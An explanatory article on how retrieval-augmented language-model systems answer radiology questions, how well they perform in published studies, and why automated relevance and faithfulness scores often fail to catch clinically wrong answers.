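# How radiologists check retrieval-augmented AI answers before clinical use

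## How a retrieval-augmented system answers a radiology question

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Search software first looks through a collection of documents, the corpus, for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then uses these passages to write its answer. The method appeals to radiologists, the physicians who diagnose disease from X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound, because a model without it relies only on its training. That training ends at some date, and where it has gaps the model may produce a hallucination, a claim with no basis in its sources or in fact. In *Enhancing LLM Performance with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Judy Gichoya of Emory University's radiology department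 compares the retrieved text to a cheat sheet.

The questions arrive as text. Many ask which disease fits the findings on a scan. In these diagnostic questions, a written description replaces the image, so a radiologist has already examined the scan. A doctor may also ask which examination to order. *Automated MRI protocoling in neuroradiology in the era of large language models* describes a system that takes the clinical question and proposes MRI sequences, along with whether the patient needs a contrast medium, an agent that makes vessels or organs stand out on the images. Contrast media also raise safety questions, and Wada and colleagues built a system for consultations about them, as Johno, Amakawa and colleagues note in *Open-source offline-deployable retrieval-augmented large language model for assisting pancreatic cancer staging* (2026). Other requests are more routine, such as when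 a guideline calls for another scan of a small lung nodule or how long a patient should fast before an examination. The accuracy figures below come from diagnosis, cancer staging and board-examination questions, so they apply to such requests only by analogy.

### One question through the pipeline

*RadioRAG* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2025) includes one of its test questions and shows how the system handled it. A six-year-old boy has had fever on and off for three months, with weight loss and constipation. Ultrasound shows a large, partly cystic mass occupying the whole right lobe of his liver. The biopsy contains atypical spindle-like cells that stain positive for the protein vimentin. The task is to identify the most likely diagnosis, and the reference answer is undifferentiated embryonal sarcoma, a rare childhood cancer.

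RadioRAG searches Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, for every question. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, first reduces the question to at most five key phrases. Here they were fever, weight loss, constipation, ultrasound-guided biopsy and liver mass. The software then fetches five articles for each phrase, 25 in this case. Only one phrase referred to the liver, and none mentioned the boy's age or the spindle cells, but the articles still included Radiopaedia's entry on this sarcoma. If the search had missed that entry, no later step could have retrieved it.

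The software then cuts the articles into passages of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Neighbouring passages share 200 tokens, so a statement that straddles a cut has a good chance of appearing whole in one of them. Designers choose these lengths to suit the corpus. Johno and colleagues used a single Japanese classification of pancreatic cancer, which they cut into passages of 1,500 tokens with an overlap of 500 to keep long guideline rules together. The MRI system used passages of at most 400 characters with no overlap, because each protocol in its guidelines had to stay separate from the next.

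Search comes next. An embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the full question, so the boy's age and his biopsy count again at this stage. For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *p*, the software computes the cosine similarity

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖),

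which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. RadioRAG keeps the three passages with the highest values. Nothing in the formula bears on whether a passage is true or up to date.

RadioRAG ranks passages by their similarity score. Johno and colleagues' system adds a second ranking step. It splits a query into sub-questions, retrieves the four nearest passages for each, and has the language model reorder them by relevance and keep the top one or two.

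The answering model then receives a prompt containing the question, the chosen passages and an instruction to answer in one sentence from that context, or to say it doesn't know. GPT-3.5-turbo had answered hepatoblastoma, a different childhood liver tumour, without retrieval, but it named the sarcoma when given the passages. Four of the six models that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested got the case wrong without retrieval, and all six got it right with RadioRAG.

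The one-sentence answer has no citation, although the software can list the articles used to produce it. Johno's system keeps the number of each passage it used and attaches these numbers to the output, so a reader can look up the passages.

### Researching each answer option

RadioRAG searches only once, so if its key phrases miss relevant material, the model has to answer with whatever the search returned. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called RaR (radiology Retrieval and Reasoning), which searches repeatedly and writes up what it finds before the answering model receives any input. Several people worked on both systems, and both were tested on the same 104 main questions.

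The researchers first gave every question four answer options. For a patient with a mass in the left atrium, the options were cardiac myxoma, papillary fibroelastoma, rhabdomyosarcoma and a blood clot. One language model reduces the question to its clinical keywords. A supervisor module, which runs on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model, writes a plan with one section per option and sends each section to a research module. That module searches Radiopaedia for the option's name, then for the name combined with case details, such as the patient's age or the imaging findings. If it finds little, it simplifies the terms or tries synonyms, and after four failed attempts it records that the evidence is insufficient.

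Each research module writes a short section with the points for and against its option and links to the Radiopaedia pages. The supervisor, which is instructed to favour no option, adds an introduction and a conclusion. The model under test receives the finished report in its prompt and picks an answer. All the models read the same report for a given question, so the experiment measures how well they use the evidence but not how well they would have gathered it themselves.

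One of the four answer options is always the right diagnosis, so RaR always searches for the right diagnosis by name. A radiologist who asks an open question supplies no such list. Wind and colleagues intend the system for open questions and introduced the options to score its answers, but their accuracy figures come from the version with options.

### What retrieval gains

In the RadioRAG experiments, which predate RaR, the models answered in free text. On 80 questions drawn from published RSNA cases, accuracy with retrieval rose from 66% to 74% for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 65% to 76% for Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4 went from 78% to 79%, and Mistral-7B stayed at 55%. Those cases were already online and might have been in the models' training data, so the team wrote 24 new questions. Retrieval improved all six models' scores on these, but with so few questions, the stronger models' gains could be due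 to chance.

Dane Weinert, a radiology resident in Los Angeles, used a fixed corpus instead, 3,689 articles published in *RadioGraphics* from 1999 to 2023. In his study, *Enhancing Large Language Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, retrieval from these articles raised GPT-4's score on 192 examination questions from 75.5% to 81.2%. According to RSNA, Command R+ also improved significantly, while Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B gained little or nothing. Mixtral was among the models that gained most from the other system, which suggests that the gain depends on how well the model, corpus and questions match. For 24 questions taken directly from *RadioGraphics* articles, the system found the right article 21 times and cited it accurately in 18 of those 21 answers.

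In the largest test, Wind and colleagues ran 25 models on the 104 questions in July and August 2025, each without retrieval, with RadioRAG-style single-step retrieval, and with RaR. Mean accuracy was 67% without retrieval, 69% with single-step retrieval and 75% with RaR, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

| Model | No retrieval | Single-step | RaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 47% | 51% | 66% |
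| GPT-3.5-turbo | 57% | 62% | 68% |
| Mistral Large | 72% | 74% | 81% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 76% | 73% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| o3 | 86% | 85% | 88% |

Averaged over all the models, RaR's advantage over both alternatives is far too large to be due to chance. On a separate set of 65 board-style questions from Munich, mean accuracy rose again, from 81% to 88%. The same reports also helped a radiologist who answered the questions alongside the models. RaR's six-point lead over single-step retrieval may come partly from its use of the answer options, since the single-step system took its search terms only from the question.

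The six largest models, taken together, showed no significant gain (*P* = 0.147), but this is weak evidence that retrieval did not help them. GPT-5's six-point difference amounts to seven questions out of 104, too few to distinguish from chance in a test of that size. Even DeepSeek-V3's rise from 76% to 86% was not significant. GPT-4o-mini compiled the report for every model, so the strongest models relied on a weaker model's work, which may have limited their gains.

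Newer results suggest that retrieval can help even strong models. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, pooled the two question sets and tested 34 models with and without a shared evidence report. With the report, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 82% to 91% and GPT-5.2's from 79% to 87%, both significant gains. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rise from 85% to 88% and DeepSeek-R1's drop from 88% to 84% could both be due to chance. In a subset of 15 models, they also measured the effects of the search and the write-up separately. Plain retrieval raised the average share of models that got a question right by two percentage points, which was not significant. The structured report added three more, which was. The benefit seems to come mostly from sorting the evidence for and against each option.

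Gains can be much larger when the corpus contains the rule that determines the answer. Johno and colleagues tested their system on staging 100 simulated pancreatic cancers from written CT findings, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the overall stage rose from 61% to 90% with retrieval. A staging classification lists which findings define each stage, whereas an encyclopaedia article on a tumour offers clues that somebody still has to weigh. In radiotherapy, *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input* reports gains of up to 16.1% on Japanese board examinations, using a corpus of Japanese textbooks and guidelines.

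These steps make answers slower. RadioRAG needed nearly two minutes per question, compared with about 30 seconds for GPT-4 alone. RaR took 324 seconds on average, compared with 54 for the unaided models, and with one large model, Qwen 3-235B, it took over 28 minutes. Such delays are tolerable for a written consultation but too long to be useful when a patient is already on the scanner table.

### Four properties of an answer

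Even with RaR, the average model got one question in four wrong. Describing such an error requires four terms that are easily confused, and a question from RadioRAG's second set helps to distinguish them. The question is which MRI contrast agent can reveal a leak at a surgical join in the bile ducts. The reference answer is gadoxetic acid.

Suppose the search returns a passage explaining that the liver passes gadoxetic acid into the bile, so that a leak shows up on the scan. The passage is relevant because it is about the question. If the model answers "gadoxetic acid", the answer is supported, because the retrieved text states or implies what the answer claims (evaluation software often calls this faithfulness). The answer is also correct, meaning that it is medically right whatever the passage says. But if the patient had a severe reaction to gadoxetic acid two years ago, the answer is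 wrong for her, even though it is still relevant, supported and correct. It is not applicable, because a correct general statement is applicable only when it also holds for the patient in question.

There are other cases in which some of the properties hold and others don't. A passage on contrast agents for brain MRI shares many words with the question but doesn't help answer it. If a model still answers "gadoxetic acid" from its training, the answer is correct but unsupported. Such answers aren't rare. Using a strict definition, a radiologist found the retrieved material relevant for only 46% of RaR's main questions, and most models answered a much larger share correctly. If the passage contains an error, a model that follows it faithfully gives an answer that is supported but false. A relevance check, which is an automated test of whether a passage or an answer is about the question asked,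 covers only the first of the four properties.

### Where a person can step in

People can catch such failures at four points, and the earliest is the choice of corpus. Someone may restrict the system to searching Radiopaedia, as Wind and colleagues did, or load a particular edition of a guideline, which they must remember to replace when the next one appears. Gichoya warns in the RSNA article that a library that overrepresents some topics and neglects others will bias the answers. Choosing the corpus carefully removes errors from every later answer, but it does not stop a model from misreading a sound passage.

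Radiologists can expose that before release by writing questions with reference answers, running the system on them and counting the mistakes, as in all the studies above. In the study by Johno and colleagues, two radiologists and a gastroenterologist also agreed on which passages of the classification contained enough evidence for each staging task, so the team could tell whether the system had failed to find the evidence or had misread it. But a test result applies only to the version tested, and Farajiamiri and colleagues point out that organisations change suppliers, update models and route questions to whichever model is cheap or available that day.

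Once the system is in use, a hospital can require per-answer review, in which a qualified person checks each answer before anyone acts on it. Only this reviewer sees both the answer and the patient's record in time to check whether the answer applies to that patient. No test set includes the woman who reacted to gadoxetic acid, for example. Per-answer review takes a radiologist's time on every question, including the many that the system answered correctly.

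A sampled audit takes less work than checking every answer. A qualified person checks a selected share of the answers, usually after use, and estimates how often the system errs. An audit can detect a decline that began after release, for example because a supplier changed the model. But by then somebody has usually acted on the sampled answers, so the audit mainly helps later patients.

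## How automated checks score relevance and support

Reviewing each answer and auditing samples both take a qualified person's time. Automated checks take almost none, so developers can run them on every question and repeat them after every change to the system. But these checks measure much less than names such as "faithfulness" and "factual correctness" suggest, and two checks with the same name may measure different things.

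### Embedding similarity

The simplest check reuses the cosine similarity from the search step. The software compares the vectors of two texts, usually a question and a passage or an answer and a reference answer. A high value means the texts are about similar things, but they may still contradict each other.

A toy embedding shows why. Each word has its own place in the vector, which holds a 1 if the sentence contains the word and a 0 if it doesn't. The cosine similarity of two sentences is then the number of words they share divided by the product of their vectors' lengths. "There is no fracture of the left femoral neck" has nine different words, so its vector has length √9 = 3. Changing "left" to "right" leaves eight shared words and a similarity of 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89. Dropping "no" leaves eight words, all of them shared, and a similarity of 8 / (3 × √8) = 0.94. "The left femoral neck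 is intact" means the same as the original but scores only 5 / (3 × √6) = 0.68. So a sentence about the wrong hip and one reporting a fracture that isn't there both score higher than a correct paraphrase.

Real embedding models process whole sentences and do better than a word count. However, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models* that these models learn what a word means from the contexts in which it appears. "Left" and "right" appear in almost identical report sentences, so their vectors are likely to be close, which pushes the similarity between a sentence and its side-swapped version nearer to 1. The size of the effect will vary between models, and a hospital could measure it by swapping sides and deleting negations in its own test sentences.

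Measured similarity scores can also disagree with human ratings. In *Evaluation of a retrieval-augmented generation system*, Fukui, Kawata and colleagues (2025) built a system that answers questions from a Japanese hospital's nuclear-medicine manuals and measured how similar each answer was to a reference answer. One question was which examination requires giving half the radioactive drug with the patient face down and half face up. The right answer is a lung scan, but GPT-3.5 named a kidney scan. Human raters gave its answer 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet its similarity to the reference was 0.58. GPT-4o's explanation of how to convert blood glucose units got 0.89 from the raters but a similarity of 0.57, probably because it was much longer than the one-line reference.

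Training on medical text improves the search without changing what the formula measures. Arzideh and colleagues trained an embedding model on questions generated from 400,000 documents at University Hospital Essen, a quarter of them radiology reports. Mean average precision, which is 1 when all the relevant passages come first in the results, rose from 0.14 to 0.27. But when the search covered only one patient's documents, the final answers were hardly any closer to the reference answers.

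Many systems also count shared keywords. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, ranked passages for questions about recovery after surgery by

score = 0.4 × embedding similarity + 0.6 × keyword overlap.

With a weight of 0.6 on similarity, the search sometimes returned passages that were on topic but clinically less precise. Keyword overlap counts a mismatch between "left" and "right", but only as one word among many.

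### Rerankers

An embedding model turns a passage into a vector before anyone asks a question. A reranker processes the question and passage together and returns one relevance score, so it can account for details that matter only for that question, such as the contrast agent named in it. Reranking takes more computation, so systems usually rerank only the passages that a faster search has already selected.

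In *Development and Multireader Evaluation of Radiological RAG-System*, Erizhokov, Gordeev and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for radiologists in Moscow. Its corpus holds 1,049 documents on topics such as safety rules, normal measurements and report templates. A combined embedding and keyword search picks 13 short passages, and the software fetches the larger section around each one. The reranker scores each section's relevance to the question, and the top five go to the answering model. The ranking broadly matched the later ratings of radiologists, who found the top-ranked sections useful most often and the fifth-ranked ones useful in only 18% of ratings.

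A reranker's input does not include the answer, so its score does not show whether the answering model used the passage properly. An outdated guideline can score as highly as its replacement if both address the question.

### The three Ragas scores

Many developers check the answer itself with Ragas, a set of scores that Es, James and colleagues (2023) designed for use without a reference answer. A language model does most of the scoring, and the original version used GPT-3.5-turbo.

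An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A doctor asks whether a 5 mm solid lung nodule in a low-risk adult needs a follow-up CT. The system retrieves a passage of four sentences:

> Solid nodules under 6 mm in low-risk adults need no routine follow-up. In high-risk adults, a CT at 12 months is optional. These rules do not apply to patients with known cancer. Nodules should be measured on thin slices.

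From this, the answering model writes:

> A 5 mm solid nodule in a low-risk adult needs no routine follow-up. In high-risk adults, a CT at 12 months is optional. These rules also apply to patients with known cancer.

**Faithfulness** is the Ragas name for support. The language model first splits the answer into a set *S* of short statements. A second prompt asks, for each statement, whether the passage supports it, and requires a brief explanation followed by yes or no. If *V* is the set of statements that get a yes, then

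*F* = |*V*| / |*S*|.

The example has three statements. The passage supports two and contradicts the third, which omits the word "not", so *F* = 2/3 = 0.67. If the language model overlooks the missing word, *F* = 1. Every statement counts equally, so an answer with nine supported statements and one dangerous error still scores 0.9. The score only measures whether the passage supports the answer, so an answer that accurately copies an outdated rule from the passage scores 1.

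**Answer relevance** works backwards. The language model receives only the answer and writes *n* questions that it could be answering. An embedding model then compares each generated question *q*ᵢ with the real question *q*:

*AR* = (1/*n*) Σ sim(*q*, *q*ᵢ),

where sim is the cosine similarity. Suppose the model generates three questions here, one about small nodules in low-risk adults, one about nodules in general and one about patients with cancer, with similarities of 0.96, 0.84 and 0.72. Then *AR* = 2.52 / 3 = 0.84. Incomplete or padded answers should score lower, because the questions they suggest drift away from the real one. Es and colleagues state that the score ignores whether the answer is true. In fact it can hardly do otherwise, since "needs no follow-up" and "needs a follow-up CT" are answers to the same question and should lead to nearly the same generated questions.

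A system can score very badly, however, when it honestly replies that the documents do not contain the answer. Erizhokov and colleagues report that a related score from another evaluation package, DeepEval, was typically 0 when their system gave this reply. A developer who tunes a system to raise this score may therefore train it to stop admitting when it lacks an answer.

**Context relevance** concerns the passage alone. The language model copies out the sentences that could help to answer the question, and

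*CR* = number of sentences copied out / number of sentences in the passage.

In the example, it would probably copy out only the first sentence, which gives *CR* = 1/4 = 0.25. Cutting the passage down to that sentence would raise the score to 1, but would also remove the exception for patients with cancer, which determines the answer for those patients.

Later software uses the Ragas name for a different list of scores. The four core scores in *ragR* (2026), a version for the programming language R, are faithfulness, answer relevance, context precision and context recall. Context recall measures whether the retrieved text contains what the reference answer needs, and context precision measures whether the useful passages rank above the useless ones. A reader who sees "a Ragas score of 0.85" has to find out which of the four is meant. Some scores need a reference answer, which developers have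 for every test question but a radiologist with a new question about a patient does not.

Es and colleagues first tested the three scores on 50 Wikipedia pages about recent events, using a question and an answer that ChatGPT wrote for each page. For faithfulness, two annotators chose between that answer and one that ChatGPT had written without the page. For answer relevance, the alternative was a deliberately incomplete answer, and for context relevance it was a passage padded with loosely related sentences. The higher-scoring option matched the annotators' choice in 95% of cases for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

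The faithfulness score's 95% is less impressive because the choice was easy. An answer written from memory about an event after the model's training ended is likely to differ from the page in several places. The experiment did not test whether the score detects one wrong side or one missing "not" in an otherwise sound answer, which a radiologist needs to know. Context relevance did worst because ChatGPT often had trouble selecting the crucial sentences, especially from long passages.

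### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answers. Ragas uses one for small, separate tasks, but a developer can also ask the judge for a score directly. The prompt then contains the question, the answer, a description of the quality to assess and often a reference answer, and the judge returns a number. Es and colleagues tried this on the same Wikipedia pairs by asking ChatGPT to score faithfulness from 0 to 10. Its scores agreed with the annotators in 72% of cases, compared with 95% for Ragas's method of checking one statement at a time. When they asked ChatGPT to choose the more faithful of two answers, agreement fell to 54%. Splitting an answer into statements evidently helps a judge, at least with models of that generation.

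Unlike a similarity score, a judge model can detect a contradiction, and it can use its medical knowledge to identify an error in the passage. But it can also make the same medical mistakes as the model it is scoring. It cannot account for details missing from the prompt, such as an allergy recorded elsewhere in the patient's file. The result also depends on the wording of the prompt and, when the judge compares two answers, on the order in which they appear.

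### How far the scores agree with experts

Four medical studies compared automated scores with human ratings, three of them in radiology or nuclear medicine. In all four, the main comparisons used scores that rely on reference answers. None compared expert ratings with the original Ragas faithfulness score, the one a hospital could run on a live question.

Fukui and colleagues had two radiological technologists and a medical physicist rate answers to 100 questions about the manuals. They then computed two newer Ragas scores, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini in turn as the judge. Factual correctness compares the claims in an answer with those in the reference answer, and context recall is the measure described above. Correlations between factual correctness and the human ratings ranged from 0.19 to 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Correlations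 between context recall and the human ratings of the retrieved passages ranged from 0.10 to 0.46.

Some of the mismatches are easy to understand. GPT-3.5 gave the blood glucose conversion factor as 18.02, where the reference had 18. Both judges scored this 0, and the raters gave it 0.44. GPT-4o once declined to describe how an inflamed thyroid looks on a scan, because the manuals didn't cover it. The raters gave that reply 0.11, but GPT-3.5 scored its factual correctness at 0.67. GPT-4o mini also tended to mark down short answers that came with extra explanation.

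The human ratings were also an imperfect standard, because the three raters agreed only moderately with one another. One of them, who had helped write the questions, scored some systems differently from the other two. No automated score can closely match ratings that vary in this way. The correlations were also lower for GPT-4o's answers than for GPT-3.5's, perhaps because most of GPT-4o's answers were good and so varied little in quality. Both judges are weak by current standards, so a newer model might agree more closely with the raters.

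The Moscow study has more raters and tests the relevance labels directly. For each of 400 questions, four of the sixteen radiologists assessed the answer and marked each of its five retrieved sections as useful or not. Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model used as a judge, labelled the same sections. Erizhokov and colleagues used each set of labels to compute contextual precision, which is high when the useful sections come first. Contextual precision was 0.886 with the radiologists' labels and 0.735 with the judge's. The correlation between the two sets of scores across questions was 0.329, which the paper calls weak in one place and moderate in another.

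Here the automated judge was stricter than the experts. The sections were long, and many contained the answer surrounded by other text from the same document. A radiologist could still find such a section useful, but the judge assessed relevance more formally. This strictness makes a good system look worse than it is. It doesn't protect against bad answers, however, because the judge's scores correlated poorly with the experts' ratings, so a high score on a particular question is a weak guide to how experts would rate the passages.

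The contrast-media study shows how a judge's criteria can change a ranking. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* (Wada, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on 100 synthetic consultations about iodinated contrast media, the kind used in CT. The systems were three commercial models, Llama 3.2 11B, which is small enough to run inside a hospital, and the same Llama model with retrieval from guidelines and local protocols. A radiologist ranked the five answers to each consultation from 1 (best) to 5 without knowing which system had written them. Three LLM judges scored the same answers against expert references, and the team turned their scores into ranks.

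| Mean rank given by | Llama 3.2 with retrieval | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.53 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3.12 | 3.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.28 | 3.72 |

All three judges ranked the retrieval system above GPT-4o mini, but the radiologist ranked it below. Wada and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to speed. Response time was one of the judges' six criteria, and the retrieval system averaged 2.6 seconds, compared with 4.9 for GPT-4o mini. The radiologist ignored speed and ranked the answers on clinical quality. Rescoring the answers without the speed criterion would show how much of the disagreement remains.

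Another possible reason is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the judges, favoured answers that repeated its own phrasing. It had written the first drafts of the entries in the retrieval system's knowledge base, which two radiologists then revised. But GPT-4o, which had no part in drafting those entries, ranked the retrieval system even higher. All four evaluators ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash as the best system and Llama without retrieval as the worst.

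In the study's best-known result, the radiologist, rather than an automated judge, found hallucinations in 8% of Llama's answers without retrieval and in none with it. The study defined a hallucination as a statement that was incorrect or contradicted guidelines and could change the patient's treatment. In one case, the model without retrieval recommended 5 to 10 mL of contrast medium for a child weighing 15 kg, and with retrieval it gave the weight-based dose of 22.5 to 30 mL. The drop in hallucinations is statistically significant, but finding none in 100 answers is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the count relies on one radiologist's reading of invented cases.

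Agreement was much higher in the postoperative study, which was not about radiology. Prabha and colleagues tested four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Faithfulness here meant agreement with a reference answer, which is closer to correctness than to support. One clinical expert scored the same answers. Spearman's rank correlation between the model's scores and the expert's, which is 1 when both rank the answers in the same order, was 0.90 for the unaided version and 0.88 for a version with extra training on postoperative questions. It was 0.82 with retrieval and 0.73 for a hybrid that combined retrieval with the extra training.

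The judge's scores matched the expert's least closely for the system that gave the best answers. Prabha and colleagues suggest that more complex systems write subtler answers, which are harder to score. Part of the decline may also be statistical. The unaided model answered all 30 questions that had nothing to do with surgery, which it should have refused, and a judge and an expert can easily agree that such answers are bad. The hybrid's scores were mostly near the maximum, so small differences of opinion had more effect on their order. Whatever the cause, a hospital can learn little from a correlation measured on a weak system about how well the judge will detect a strong system's rare errors. The judge also came from the same family as the models it scored and may have made the same mistakes.

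The same study shows that relevance scores may not reflect gains in accuracy, even when people assign them. Three clinicians rated how sensible, specific and interesting each reply was, giving the unaided model an average of 2.5 out of 3 and the hybrid 2.4. Over the same 150 questions, the share of correct answers rose from 68% to 97%, partly because only the improved versions had instructions to refuse off-topic questions.

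### Comparing versions of a system

Automated scores are easier to justify when a developer is choosing between versions of a system. An expert review as large as the one in Moscow requires 1,600 readings of an answer, each with five retrieved sections to assess, which is too much work to repeat every time a programmer changes the length of the passages. Erizhokov and colleagues used automated scores on 100 questions while they adjusted how the system split documents and ranked results, and had radiologists review only the final version.

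This can work even if the scores for single answers are unreliable, because random errors tend to cancel out over a hundred questions. In the nuclear-medicine study, both judges ranked the four versions of the system in the same order as the human raters. "Hybrid" here means embedding search combined with keyword search, and all scores are out of 100.

| Search and answering model | Human rating | Factual correctness (GPT-3.5) | Factual correctness (GPT-4o mini) | Embedding similarity |
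|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, GPT-4o | 84.0 | 67.7 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| Embedding only, GPT-4o | 81.3 | 65.7 | 46.3 | 55.9 |
| Hybrid, GPT-3.5 | 69.7 | 52.5 | 41.8 | 62.7 |
| Embedding only, GPT-3.5 | 69.2 | 49.3 | 41.0 | 59.5 |

The match in four places is less informative than it seems. In the human ratings, only the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, so the judges had just one clear difference to reproduce. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, even that difference missed the study's threshold for significance.

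Adding more questions doesn't cancel out errors that always favour the same kind of answer. Embedding similarity scored both GPT-3.5 versions above both GPT-4o versions, the opposite of the raters' order. Speed had a similar effect in the contrast-media study, where it repeatedly counted in the retrieval system's favour. Before using a score to choose between versions, a developer can have experts rate a small sample of answers from each and check whether their ratings give the same order.

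The comparison also has to use the same judge and the same questions throughout. As judges, GPT-3.5 gave the best nuclear-medicine system 67.7 for factual correctness, and GPT-4o mini gave the same answers 51.3. In Moscow, the judge sometimes failed to return a score within five minutes, and the team left those questions out of the average. If one version of a system produces longer texts that time out more often, its average covers a different set of questions from the other version's.

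## Wrong answers that pass a relevance check

If a hospital had a relevance check that never made a mistake, it could set up a relevance gate, a rule that releases an answer only if the retrieved text is about the question. This would stop some bad answers. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a test question about whether poison ivy is contagious between people. The search returned texts about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and the model wrote about the character.

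An answer can be wrong even when the retrieved passages are on topic. A passage may be false or outdated. The model may misinterpret it or fail to use the sentence that determines the correct answer. The answer may leave out an important caution, or give a correct rule that doesn't apply to the patient.

### Outdated and misread passages

Advice on lung nodules, for example, can be relevant but out of date. Nodules are small spots in the lung that are usually harmless but occasionally turn out to be early cancers. Many radiologists use recommendations from the Fleischner Society, a group of chest specialists, to decide which nodules to scan again. *Guidelines for management of incidental pulmonary nodules detected on CT images* (MacMahon, Naidich and colleagues, 2017) revised the society's 2005 guideline on solid nodules and its 2013 guideline on subsolid ones, which look partly or wholly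 hazy on CT. The revision raised the size at which a nodule needs follow-up (Grewal and Mehta, *Incidental Pulmonary Nodules*, 2018). A passage from the 2005 guideline is therefore about the right subject but may recommend a scan that the current guideline does not.

Filtering documents by date only partly solves this. It can remove the 2005 edition but not a later article that repeats the old threshold. A strict age limit could also remove the right document, the 2017 edition, which is nine years old but still cited in a 2026 editorial, Lam's *Pulmonary nodule management*. Terms change too. *A new framework for pulmonary nodules* (McIntosh, 2026) reports that the Fleischner Society has updated its glossary, including the terms that define nodule size, so an older passage may use a familiar word for a different range of sizes.

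In other cases the passage is sound but the model applies it wrongly. Kim and colleagues found several examples when they compared GPT-4o's answers with and without retrieval. Without retrieval, the model judged 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin to be normal. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL, which did not fit the case. When asked for the safest single dose of the painkiller Advil, the model answered 400 mg. Several retrieved studies had used 400 mg as the standard adult dose but had not examined which dose was safest.

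A support check could also miss the prolactin error, because 28 is above the limit in the passage. The mistake is assuming that the limit applies to this case.

### Evidence that the model does not use

One of RaR's test questions is about a 15-year-old boy with frequent nosebleeds whose spine X-rays incidentally show a nodule in his right lung. The reference answer is a pulmonary varix, a widened vein. Wind and colleagues report that all 25 models wrongly diagnosed an arteriovenous malformation, an abnormal connection between an artery and a vein. Nosebleeds are a familiar clue to this malformation. But according to RaR's evidence report, a varix has no such connection, and Wind and colleagues argue that this should have ruled out the malformation. The radiologist who took the same test also chose the malformation at first, but corrected the answer after reading the report.

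The example is inconclusive because the question, as printed in the supplement, does not specify whether the boy's nodule had a connection between an artery and a vein. Without that finding, a general description of a varix cannot rule out a malformation. The models may have failed to use the evidence, but the question may also have contained too little information to answer correctly.

A clearer case in the same analysis involved a two-year-old with a large lung mass. The correct diagnosis was pleuropulmonary blastoma, a rare cancer of early childhood. Most models relied on the biopsy, which suggested a muscle-type tumour, and did not account for the child's age and the imaging findings. The radiologist combined all three and got the diagnosis right.

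Kim and colleagues measured a similar problem in general medicine by giving GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 16 passages per question. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages and Llama cited 28%. When a passage supported an essential point but GPT-4o did not cite it, the model's answer included the point 61% of the time, compared with 65% when it answered the same questions without any passages. Kim and colleagues suggest that the other passages may have distracted it.

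### A missing caution

The faithfulness score cannot detect omissions. In the earlier nodule example, the answer scored 0.67 because it wrongly extended the guideline to patients with known cancer. If the model had left out the sentence about cancer, the score would have been 1. Either answer could mislead a doctor whose patient has cancer.

The search can leave out a guideline's cautions before the model writes anything. If the software splits the guideline between a rule and its exceptions, the search may rank the passage with the rule first, and that passage is relevant, but the model never receives the passage with the exceptions.

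Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such gaps are common. For each question, they had a list of must-have statements, the points a good answer has to contain. Their experts counted a passage as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one of them. All 16 passages together supported only 33% of these statements, so a passage can count as relevant even when the retrieved text lacks most of what the doctor needs. However, the statements cover all kinds of essential content, so the figure does not measure how often cautions in particular are missing.

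### A correct rule for the wrong patient

The 2017 Fleischner guideline on lung nodules excludes some groups of patients, including people with suppressed immune systems, and a doctor can easily miss this. In an invented case, a 52-year-old woman who has never smoked takes immunosuppressants after a kidney transplant. A CT scan after a car accident happens to show a solid 5 mm nodule in her lung. Her doctor asks the system whether a 5 mm solid nodule in a low-risk adult needs a follow-up CT. The system retrieves the Fleischner rule and answers that the nodule needs no routine follow-up.

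The answer is relevant, supported and correct for the question as the doctor typed it, but the rule does not cover this woman. According to a summary by 2 Minute Medicine, a service that reviews medical studies for clinicians, the guideline does not apply to:

- patients younger than 35
- immunocompromised patients
- patients with known or suspected cancer outside the lungs
- people undergoing lung cancer screening

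In a patient with a suppressed immune system, a small nodule may be an infection that needs prompt treatment. Not every such patient needs another CT. The guideline makes no recommendation for her, so her doctors have to decide on other grounds whether she needs one, but the system's answer makes the matter look settled.

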